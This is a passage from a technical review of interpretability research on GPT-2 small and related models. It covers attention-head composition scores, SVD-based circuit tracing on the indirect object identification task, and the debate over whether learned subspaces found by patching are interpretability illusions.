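Deleting the selected plane removes 82–96% of the gain in all six models. Whether the plane is an induction subspace depends on what else the deletion damages, because general damage to a model's predictions would also make it worse at predicting repeated tokens.

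The evidence for GPT-2 small is fairly good. The loss on the first random block rises only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, while the loss on the repeated block jumps from 0.25 to 11.89. Activation PCA raises the first-block loss to 18.40, a sign of much broader damage. But the plane clearly matters for more than copying random sequences, because the loss on ordinary text also rises by 1.6 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to a fifth of its former value.

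In the Pythia models, the damage is too great to attribute to induction. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Pythia-2.8B's loss rises by 9.7 nats, so the model is no better than uniform guessing if its original loss was above 1.1 nats, which is very likely for a model of its size. Position PCA destroys slightly more of the gain in that model and does less damage to ordinary text.

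The deletion method may account for some of this. Subtracting VVᵀx sets the stream's coordinates in the plane to zero, which removes their averages along with their variation. Wang rejects zeroing when he ablates heads, because later components depend on the average output and removing it can make a head look more important than it is. The same objection applies to a subspace. Holding the two coordinates at their averages would be a fairer test of whether their variation carries the signal for induction.

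Selecting the directions by position matters a great deal. When Wang instead chose the two directions with the largest eigenvalues in Pythia-160m, deleting them destroyed only 46% of the gain. Pooling the weights therefore finds heavily used directions, and Wang relied on a prior belief about induction to pick out the relevant ones. The low figures for position PCA in GPT-2 show that position alone isn't enough either. But ten candidates allow 45 pairs, and the eigenvalue check covers only one of them in one model, so it is hard to tell how special the selected pair is.

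The random plane is a weak control, much as k/d was a weak baseline for variance, because a random direction is unlikely to be among those that many components use heavily. Almost any leading eigenvector should do more damage. Activation PCA is a stronger control. It destroys more of the gain than the selected plane in GPT-2 medium and large, although it also raises text loss more. The PCA and selected planes can also be fairly similar. Their closest directions have a cosine of 0.83 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.29 in GPT-2 small.

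Wang excludes GPT-Neo-125M because deleting even a random plane in that model destroys 60–98% of the gain. He links this fragility to a single dimension that holds 43% of the residual stream's variance. The exclusion is reasonable, since no deletion could stand out against such a control. But the experiment therefore can't work for every model, and one should try random deletions before interpreting the deletion of a learned subspace.

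### Ignoring the strength of each direction

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, question the composition score itself. Because the score weights each direction by its singular value, a few strong directions can dominate it even when two heads otherwise use different subspaces. Their alternative, the projection kernel, treats all of a head's directions equally:

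PK = Σ cos²θ_i

The sum runs over the 64 principal angles θ_i between the space a head writes to and the space a later head's queries, keys or values read from. It ranges from 0 for orthogonal spaces to 64 for identical ones. PK/64 is the row-space overlap defined earlier, with the earlier head's output space in place of the learned subspace. In GPT-2 small, PK for random spaces averages 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

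The kernel gave clearer results than the composition score in a two-layer attention-only model. It was large for only two K-composition pairs, each linking one of the top two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree closely across all head pairs, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this fall is a selection effect, because the cutoff removes pairs that score low on both measures. Still, a researcher who inspects only the strongest links will see quite different networks depending on the measure.

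To judge which network is better, Yamagiwa and colleagues used 36 heads with labels based on earlier research into how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. They ranked head pairs by each measure and used the area under the precision–recall curve to check how high the labelled heads ranked. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.25 here, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The kernel averaged 0.395, and the composition score averaged 0.265. The kernel also had the higher average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

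These figures favour the kernel, but the margin is modest and the test is indirect. The labels come mostly from one task, so a strong link between two unlabelled heads counts as an error even if the model uses it for something else. The main comparison also leaves layer normalisation out of the weights, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that composition scores change substantially after preprocessing that simplifies the weights. Wang folds normalisation in before computing his scores, so the comparison doesn't show that the kernel would outperform his map. The kernel also ignores gain, as row-space overlap does, which is a weakness when testing learned subspaces.

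The kernel showed that the input and output spaces of L4H7, a head in GPT-2 small, align with those of many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found from its attention patterns that each position mostly attends to itself. The head could therefore collect signals from earlier layers and relay them to later ones. But the residual stream already carries those signals forward, so the alignment alone doesn't establish that later heads depend on L4H7.

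The kernel misses some known connections. Earlier work on the name task found that induction heads and heads that detect a repeated token influence later heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. The kernel between the earlier heads' output spaces and the later heads' key space is small, and these links are missing even from a diagram of the 30 strongest connections of each type.

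## Name signals between attention heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", because John is already the giver. This task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences. It preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. They then used patching to trace which heads produce this preference and how those heads communicate. Researchers can look for these known connections in the weights.

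### The circuit found by patching

The method, path patching, replaces a head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct paths to a chosen later component. If the logit difference between the two names falls, the connection matters. Working backwards from the logits, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads. Three groups form the main route:

- Duplicate-token heads, such as L3H0, act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
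- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word. L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal through their values.
- Name-mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, read the S-inhibition heads' output through their queries. It makes them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

Induction heads supply the same signal by another route, using previous-token heads that write to their keys.

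Most of the signal is about the repeated name's position. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly need a signal for whether to suppress the first name or the second, which could take very few dimensions.

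The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the logit difference, but the list is incomplete. Removing all three name-mover heads lowers the difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over. A connection that appears in the weights but not in this circuit may therefore be real.

### Whole-head scores miss the connections

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested whether the weights alone show these connections. They took one pair of heads for each kind of composition:

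| Writer | Reader | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0, duplicate-token head | L7H9, S-inhibition head | Value |
| L7H9, S-inhibition head | L9H9, name-mover head | Query |
| L4H11, previous-token head | L5H5, induction head | Key |

The composition scores of whole heads were too noisy to identify the known connections. A head did not reliably score higher with its known partner than with a random head.

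Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each head into simpler parts. SVD writes a head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 components:

W = Σ s_j u_j v_jᵀ

Component j reads a value along one direction v_j, multiplies it by a gain s_j, and writes the result along one direction u_j. The input directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the output directions. One can then score each component separately against the later head's matrix R.

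The relation between the two kinds of score explains why the whole-head score can miss a connection. Because the components are orthogonal,

C² = Σ q_j C_j², with C_j² = ‖Ru_j‖² / ‖R‖²

where q_j is component j's share of the writer's squared weight. The whole-head C² is thus a weighted average of the components' values. Each C_j² is also the gain-weighted overlap between the reader and the direction u_j, so scoring a component is the same check one would apply to a learned direction.

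Suppose the writer and the reader each have 64 equal singular values in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The table compares three ways their subspaces could be related.

| Relation between the heads | Whole-head C | Highest component C | Typical component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orientation | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| One shared direction, the rest random | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| All 64 directions shared | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

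If the two heads share one direction, the component that carries it scores 3.5 times the chance level, but the whole-head score rises by only 8%. By the variance formula given earlier, C² is then about eight standard deviations above its random mean, but that wouldn't distinguish the pair from other trained heads, many of which lie further from chance.

### The components that carry the signal

Scoring individual components made the value and query connections much clearer. Components are numbered from zero in order of decreasing gain. Component 2 of the S-inhibition head L8H6, when paired with L9H9, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, such as component 6 in L7H9. When Merullo and colleagues scored the components of L3H0 against component 6 of L7H9, components 1 and 2 stood out. On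 long sequences of random tokens, activations along these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

To test whether these components carry the inhibition signal, Merullo and colleagues zeroed one singular value at a time. They measured the inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the other name. Removing the S-inhibition component with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it had little effect in L7H3. These reductions are modest, but each edit leaves three other S-inhibition heads intact.

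A stronger test keeps one component in each S-inhibition head and removes the rest. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the components kept were those with the highest composition scores, and to 0.04 when they were those with the largest singular values. The composition score therefore identified components that a ranking by singular value alone would have missed.

The components also control which name L9H9 avoids. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of L8H10 with different multiples of component 1's output direction. Multiples of one sign suppressed the first name and multiples of the other sign suppressed the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and components outside the channel did not have this effect. A composition score has no sign, so it could identify this direction but couldn't show which sign corresponds to which name.

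These replacements could use values that the model never produces, so Merullo and colleagues also copied the components' values between similar sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and made the model prefer the other name in 35% of cases. A direction trained for this purpose by gradient descent reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The weight-based method came close to these results without training a direction, which is encouraging.

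The same channel affects a task with more than two candidates. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three S-inhibition components to values based on the correct object's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and to about 51% with eight, which is roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Because the experimenters supplied the answer's position, the result shows how much the channel can control, but not that the model normally finds the right setting by itself.

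### The missing key component

The method failed on the third pair. No component of L4H11 stood out in its key composition with L5H5, although patching shows that induction heads depend on previous-token heads through their keys.

The likely reason is that this connection needs many dimensions. For induction, the key at a position must identify the previous token, which could be any of tens of thousands, whereas a signal for "first name or second name" needs only one dimension. If a connection is spread evenly over a head's components, all of them score higher and none is an outlier, as in the last row of the numerical example. The whole-head scores in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* support this explanation, since they do link L4H11 strongly to the induction heads.

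The lack of an outlier is therefore no evidence that a connection is absent. The whole-head score works better for broad channels and the component score for narrow ones, so a search needs both. Even two low scores would not rule out a connection, because path patching also counts routes through MLP layers.

A test of a learned subspace should therefore score the whole subspace as well as its individual directions. It also matters what the subspace is supposed to carry, because finding no dominant direction would count more against a claimed yes-or-no signal than against one that identifies a token.

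### Choosing components after the circuit is known

Merullo and colleagues knew from patching which heads to examine, and then looked for the highest-scoring component in each. Some component must score highest, so its rank alone is weak evidence. If 64 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The top score in L8H6 is five standard deviations above the mean, far more than this. Splitting both heads gives 4,096 pairs of components, so a high top score is more likely to arise by chance. With random orientations, the best pair would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.14, nearly four times what would be expected for a single pair.

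The ablations partly address this concern. Merullo and colleagues also removed the other components one at a time, and the largest effects generally came from the components with the highest composition scores. But this only validates the choice of component within heads already known to matter, and finding the right heads from the weights is a harder test.

For that test, Merullo and colleagues started from component 6 of L7H9 and looked for heads that compose strongly with it. Many heads from the known circuit stood out, but the researchers judged this by eye and had taken the starting component from that same circuit. In a wider search, they scored the best component of every head before layer 9 against L9H9's queries. Component 0 of L8H3, a head outside the known circuit, scored highest, but removing that component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

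On the name task, the strongest connection by weight hardly affects L9H9's attention at the component's ordinary values, although scaling the component up does change that attention. The connection may matter on other tasks, since L8H3 tends to attend to plausible continuations. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", L8H3 gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that fit the verb, compared with 5% for nouns that did not. Adding a large multiple of component 0's output direction raised L9H9's average attention from 9% to 12% on the tokens that L8H3 selects, but the results were inconsistent across examples. This is weak evidence for a second circuit. Anyone claiming that this kind of weight-based search works would first need to repeat the selection on heads outside the known circuit.

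### Which components act on a given input

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, argue that a fixed score is not enough because the relevant components depend on the input. They apply SVD to W_QK, so each component pairs one query direction with one key direction. They then run the model and calculate how much each component adds to a given attention score. They treat the largest group of terms that sums to zero or less as noise. The remaining components, usually no more than 20 of 64 and often only two or three, account for nearly the whole score.

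L8H6 consistently used about six components when it attended strongly to one token, and a completely different set when it did not. L3H0 used many, as expected for a head that compares whole tokens. L4H11 mostly used one component, which is enough to identify adjacent positions. Its attention can therefore depend on a low-dimensional signal even if the content it writes for the induction heads occupies many dimensions.

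Restricting the analysis to these components also helped to identify the heads that write the signal. L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, which are known to connect to L9H9, stood out as contributors to its queries only under this restriction, because many earlier heads also appeared to contribute without it. Franco and Crovella traced the connections back through the network on 256 sentences. Of the heads in the most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the known circuit, and these made up 69% of the circuit's heads. The agreement is moderate, though the known circuit is an imperfect standard.

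Their trace depends on the input, unlike a composition score, but it needs only the states from an unmodified run. They checked it by editing the signal on individual connections. Removing the signal made the model worse at the task in almost every case they tested, and strengthening it made the model better. For comparison, they repeated the edits with randomly chosen components that the head was not using. The edits were small, usually leaving a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the original and modified states.

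Singular directions may not match the signals a model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out that singular directions are orthogonal, so several signals can each match one only if the signals are nearly orthogonal too. Its theory gives conditions for such a match, and the theory's predictions held in GPT-2 and Pythia. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, trained a mask to select singular directions across GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers. Keeping about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy on the name task, compared with 79% for the full model, and reproduced the full model's predictions better than keeping the largest or random directions. This supports singular directions as units of analysis, but selecting them required training on the task.

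### Larger models and rotary encodings

Rotary position encodings, which many newer models use, complicate the query and key scores. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score becomes

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ_(i−j) W_K x_j

where Θ depends on the distance between the two positions. A head therefore has a different effective QK matrix for every distance. If W_Q and W_K both have full rank, the row space on the key side is the same at every distance, because a rotation removes no dimensions. But the gain on each key direction, and the query direction it matches, can change. Row-space overlap with the keys survives, while gain-weighted overlap and component scores may not. Value composition is unaffected because the rotation doesn't enter the OV matrix.

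Merullo and colleagues found by patching that Pythia-160m has an S-inhibition head, L6H6, which communicates with a name-mover head mainly through a single component. An induction head also had strong value composition with that component. The narrow channel therefore appears in a second model. They did not compute query or key scores for rotary models, so the weights alone did not establish the channel's query connection.

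*SVD-Attention* (2026) applies SVD to one unrotated QK matrix per head in Llama-2 7B, but describes this as a diagnostic approximation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid the approximation by moving the rotation from the weights into the hidden states, so that a single QK matrix gives the correct score at every distance between tokens. This requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, which they confirmed in the models they studied. But an earlier head's output must then be rotated by an amount that depends on its position. The method works for tracing a particular input, but a score computed only from weights would still vary with distance.

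Franco and colleagues traced the name task in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They split the signal into pairs of one earlier component and one singular direction. From the recorded states, they calculated which pairs would have to be absent for a head's attention to fall below a threshold. Most of the signals they found used only one singular direction. Removing groups of these signals often affected performance on the name task, even though it barely changed the hidden state.

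The narrow channels found in GPT-2 small thus also appear in Gemma-2 2B, a rotary model more than ten times its size, at least when activations help to select them. Their meaning was less clear in the larger model. In an automated test with a language model as judge, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, compared with 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

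The traces also show that the same connection can carry different signals within one task. In GPT-2 small, L9H9 received markedly different query signals depending on whether the correct name came first or second. When it came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and L8H6 wrote a matching signal at the last word. When it came first, L9H9 relied on more general signals about sentence structure. A learned direction that matches only one of these signals could overlap strongly with L9H9's query matrix and still have little effect on half of the sentences.

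## A learned direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small

On the name task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write the repeated name's position into the residual stream at the last word, and the name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues found no significant role for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, nevertheless trained a direction in this MLP's neuron activations that shifts the model's preference between the names. They used the MLP's output matrix to argue that the model doesn't normally use this direction.

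### Training the direction and splitting it

The learned direction is a unit vector v in the space of the layer's 3,072 neuron activations at the last word. Makelov and colleagues trained v by DAS on several hundred pairs of sentences. Training rewarded a patch, with no upper limit, for raising the logit difference in favour of the correct name when that name had the same position (first or second) in both sentences, and for lowering the difference when its position differed.

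The test used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training. Each test pair had two sentences with the same names in opposite orders, such as "Then, Mary and John" and "Then, John and Mary". Both sentences have the same correct answer but opposite position signals, so a patch that transfers the signal should shift the model's prediction towards the wrong name. The test measures the percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

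Patching along v reduced the difference by 46.7%. But replacing all 3,072 of the layer's activations with their values from the other sentence increased it by 8%, so the model became slightly more confident in the correct name.

Because the neurons act only through the layer's output matrix W_out, Makelov and colleagues split v into a part inside that matrix's null space and a part inside its row space:

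v = v_null + v_row

Patching along the null-space part necessarily had no effect on the logit difference, and patching along the row-space part reduced it by 13.5%. Most of the 46.7% reduction therefore appears only when patching along the two parts as a single direction.

### Dormant and causally disconnected directions

Makelov and colleagues explain this by distinguishing causally disconnected subspaces from dormant ones. Causally disconnected subspaces have no effect on the output at any value, while dormant ones could change it but hardly do at the values they take on ordinary inputs. The null space of W_out is causally disconnected because W_out maps it to zero. Weights alone can't establish that a subspace is dormant, because that depends on the values it takes on ordinary inputs.

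A patch along v measures how far the two sentences differ along v and adds that multiple of v to the state. If the sentences differ mainly along v_null, which has no effect on the output matrix's result, the multiple is large. The patch then also moves the state by a large amount along v_row, where the sentences barely differ, and this change does affect the result.

The account also predicts which mixture has the largest effect. If v combines a disconnected and a dormant unit direction at an angle α, the size of the effect is proportional to cos α sin α, which is greatest at 45°, where both parts have length 0.71. In the trained direction, the null-space (disconnected) part had length 0.65 and the row-space (dormant) part had length 0.75. A random direction would have lengths of about 0.87 and 0.50, so training moved v away from a random mixture and close to the predicted one.

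These lengths create a problem for the static test. The row-space overlap of v is 0.75², or about 0.56, compared with a chance level of 0.25. By this measure, W_out responds to the learned direction more than twice as much as to a random one, so a researcher who checked only the overlap would have concluded that the network reads the direction.

To test whether the row-space part is dormant, Makelov and colleagues scaled both parts to unit length and projected the activations from ordinary sentences onto each. Sentences with the correct name first separated from those with the correct name second much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part. This is a static test because it uses only weights and unmodified runs, and it agrees with the patching results. It improves on measuring variance along all of v because it checks whether the part the matrix reads is the part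 that varies.

They also examined what the layer writes along the direction to which the name-mover heads are most sensitive. Without a patch, the layer's output along this direction differed only slightly between the two kinds of sentence. After patching along v, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, they ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the same size as the real layer's. They then took the change that the patch caused in this MLP's output and added it to the real layer's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference more than v did. Such a direction therefore requires only that the MLP is located where the residual stream already carries the signal.

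In the other, they trained a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 62%. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a null-space part and a row-space part, and patched the 200-dimensional space these parts span. Patching this larger space reduced the difference by only 17%, even though it contains the original subspace. If patching the original subspace had transferred a signal the layer was already sending, adding dimensions should not have removed most of the effect. The extra dimensions allow the null-space parts to change without changing the row-space parts.

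### How common the effect could be

Makelov and colleagues argue that almost any MLP layer between a writer and a reader should contain a direction like v. Two conditions are sufficient. First, the layer must be able to write along the direction that carries the signal. It can, because W_out has full rank, so some combination of neurons produces any chosen output. Second, the activations for the two classes of input must differ within the null space of W_out. They probably do, because the classes already differ in the residual stream, which the MLP reads, and the MLP's nonlinear function keeps them roughly separable. In GPT-2 small, inner products between differences of inputs to that function predicted the corresponding inner products in the null space with an r² of about 0.8 or more in every layer except layer 0.

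They found the same pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they trained a direction for each of a set of fact pairs so that patching along it would, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the row-space part of the direction, and replacing the whole MLP state had almost no effect.

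The finding is also relevant to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to W_out. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction. Removing that direction's null-space part reduced the score for installing the new fact below 0.001, where 1 would mean certainty. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

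In the factual experiment, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this misuses DAS, which should be trained on many examples and tested on unseen ones. A direction trained on one pair may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on new facts. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, which was tested on new names and a new template.

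### The same signal in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, again at the last word. Here they had to choose which matrices should define the row space. Many heads read the stream after this point, and the row spaces of all their query matrices together span all 768 dimensions, so using all of them would make every direction count as read.

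They used the query matrices of the three name-mover heads instead. Stacked, these have 192 rows, so the chance level is again 0.25. The learned direction has 91% of its length in this row space, an overlap of about 0.83.

| What the patch replaces | MLP activations: decrease / wrong name predicted | Residual stream: decrease / wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |
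| Learned direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% / 0.0% | 13.9% / 0.4% |

Removing the null-space part hardly weakens the effect of the residual-stream direction. The null-space part still has an effect of 13.9% because "null" means only that it doesn't change three heads' queries. Other components, including the backup name-mover heads, can read it.

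Two other checks support this direction. Makelov and colleagues calculated the gradient of the name-mover heads' attention with respect to the residual stream, which gives the direction that shifts their attention between the names most efficiently. Its cosine with the learned direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The team also took the dot product of each component's output with the learned direction in unmodified runs on ordinary sentences. Only the S-inhibition heads produced values that depended on the order of the names. The MLP layer did not write this signal, although its weights would allow it to, since W_out maps the layer's own learned direction v to almost the same direction in the stream.

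Patching had already identified which components read the direction, as in the previous section's search, so the weights only confirmed a connection between known endpoints.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values through the writing weights w₁ = (1, 0, 1), and the reading weights w₂ = (0, 2, 1) combine them:

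h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit varies but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is zero for every input, so it is dormant. The third carries the signal. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit, but patching along v from an input x′ still changes the output from x to x′.

A formula from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows why. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state, which is simply w₂ here. To first order, patching along a unit direction v changes the output by

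(w·v)(v·Δ)

For a linear network the formula is exact. The factor w·v measures how strongly the output responds to v, and v·Δ measures how much the inputs vary along v. With Δ = (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1), the factors are

w·v = 2/√2 = √2, v·Δ = (x′ − x)/√2

The product of w·v and v·Δ is x′ − x, the full effect. But w·v comes entirely from the second unit, and v·Δ entirely from the first. A read test and a variance test would therefore each give a correct positive result, but for different parts of v, which are not connected in the unmodified network.

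The static scores don't separate v from the third unit, the direction e₃ = (0, 0, 1) that really carries the signal:

| Direction | Row-space overlap with w₂ | Share of variance | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | x′ − x |
| e₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | x′ − x |

The overlap expected by chance is 1/3, so v scores above chance and e₃ below it. With one output and states that vary along one line, the squared effect equals ‖w‖²‖Δ‖² times the product of the two scores. That product is 0.1 for both directions. Passing both tests therefore predicts only that patching will work, which isn't in dispute.

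### When the row-space test can discriminate

The test that exposed the MLP direction fails in this small network. The row space of w₂ is the single line through (0, 2, 1). Projecting v onto it gives

v_row = (√2/5)(0, 2, 1) ≈ (0, 0.57, 0.28)

The projection has a component on the third unit, which v did not. Scaled to unit length, it becomes r = (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along r has the effect

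(w·r)(r·Δ) = √5 · (x′ − x)/√5 = x′ − x

Removing the null-space part leaves the full effect, so v passes. Any other direction would also pass unless it lay wholly in the null space, because the row space is one-dimensional and the projection would lie along w, as r does. The result is always w·Δ, the effect of replacing the whole state, so the test gives no evidence about the particular direction being examined.

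The test works after a small change to the network. Suppose the hidden units first pass through an output matrix with the rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a later component adds twice the first result to the second. The network still computes y = x, but the row space of the output matrix now contains the second and third units as separate dimensions. The row-space part of v is the second unit, which never varies, so patching along it does nothing and the test now rejects v. The third unit's direction, e₃, lies entirely in the row space and keeps its full effect, so the test accepts it.

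The row space therefore needs enough dimensions to keep a dormant direction separate from one that carries a signal. The row space of W_out has 768 dimensions, so the test could tell the two apart in GPT-2 small. It would lose this ability if the reader were a single direction, such as the gradient of the logit difference.

The formula also gives an estimate of how dormant the row-space part was. Patching along that part alone reduced the logit difference by 13.5%. The part has length 0.75 within v, so its own variation should contribute about 0.75² × 13.5, or 7.6 percentage points. The other 39 points must come from variation along the null-space part. The two sentences in a pair would then have to differ about six times as much along the null-space part as along the row-space part, with both scaled to unit length. This estimate is rough because GPT-2 isn't linear and the percentages are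 averages, but it fits the difference in spread.

### The objection to calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the description of v as an illusion. They argue that ordinary inputs generally produce variation in the null space of whatever comes next, so a genuine representation can lie partly in that null space. The layer's dimensions support this argument, since a random direction in the MLP activations has about 75% of its squared length in the null space of W_out, while the learned direction has only about 42%. A large null-space component is therefore normal and can't count against a direction.

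They support the argument with the three-unit network. They split e₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with the row-space part retains only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject e₃.

The 20% figure assumes that the row-space part keeps its original length. That part enters the formula twice, so shrinking it by some factor shrinks the effect by the square of that factor. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code scales both parts to unit length, which they expect to make the result worse. But the scaled part is (0, 2, 1)/√5 again, which restores the full effect. Without scaling, the supposedly illusory v would retain 40%, twice as much as e₃. Neither version of the test gives the answer Makelov and colleagues want in this network,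 so the objection to using it there still holds, but the 20% figure doesn't show that the original test rejects e₃.

Their point about the choice of axes is stronger. Like the residual stream, this hidden layer can rotate together with the weights on either side. Makelov and colleagues give such a rotation themselves:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is v, carries the signal.
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 is disconnected.
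- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3 is dormant.

In these coordinates, the old third unit equals −0.82 d₂ + 0.58 d₃, a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, while v appears to be the direction that actually carries the input. Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, in which the output becomes x − x + x. They conclude that the network contains two copies of its input and that intervening on either is legitimate.

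They also doubt that the MLP result shows much. Patching along v made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret such a low rate as a failure to find relevant structure. A percentage decrease in logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half while the prediction stays the same.

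That example is not typical of the sentences here. At the average logit difference of 3.3, GPT-2 small favours the correct name by about 27 to 1, and a 46.7% decrease in that difference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three are its main readers, so no single component should be expected to reverse the answer alone. The effect is real but much too weak to show that v is where the model represents position.

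Wu and colleagues also conclude that attention supplies the signal and that the MLP layers contribute almost nothing. When they repeated the search, their patches were 4% accurate in the MLP activations and 70% accurate in the residual stream after layer 8. Accuracy rose from about 11% at the input of layer 8 to 69% at its output, and patching the output of the layer's attention heads gave 48%. The two groups disagree about whether an intervention that works through the MLP is misleading or reveals an additional causal structure.

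### Whether components are natural boundaries

Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are artificial in the three-unit network, but they justify the labels in a real transformer by its architecture. Making v look like the natural carrier in GPT-2 would require a rotation that mixes MLP activations with the residual stream. They think such mixtures produce worse explanations because attention heads and MLP layers have different functions. Heads often manipulate text in the context, as on the name task, whereas studies of factual recall tend to implicate MLP layers.

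They also consider whether the MLP layer contains two genuine position signals that cancel. Patching the whole layer would then have no effect, while patching along v would reveal one of the signals. They acknowledge they can't rule this out for any given layer, and researchers have found whole heads that oppose each other. But they argue that the same reasoning would apply to nearly every MLP layer between a writer and a reader, including one with random weights. It would be surprising if all those layers contained strong signals that happened to cancel.

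This is the better of the two arguments because it doesn't require a theory of what counts as a component. If the effect survives randomising the weights, it isn't evidence that training put a signal there. The row-space test still depends on the architecture to be meaningful. The three-unit network and its version with a two-row output matrix compute the same function, but the test can distinguish v from e₃ only in the version with the extra boundary.

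### Effects larger than the whole state

Replacing only the residual-stream direction that passed every check reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% reduction from replacing the entire residual stream at that position. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out this gap. To first order, replacing the remaining 767 dimensions must have raised the logit difference, partly offsetting the reduction.

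This is common in learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in six small models on tasks from six published sources. Each site was the residual stream at one layer and one part of the sentence. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole state. At 4,300 sites, it had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with another part of the sentence. They identify the same signature here as in the MLP layer, though most of the effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

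Those sites were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because they consider it less prone to illusions. They reason that every signal at the last word must pass through the stream at that position, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. A learned direction in the stream can still combine variation that later components ignore with a response that ordinary inputs never trigger. Patching at an earlier word adds a further complication, because the output also depends on the states at other words.

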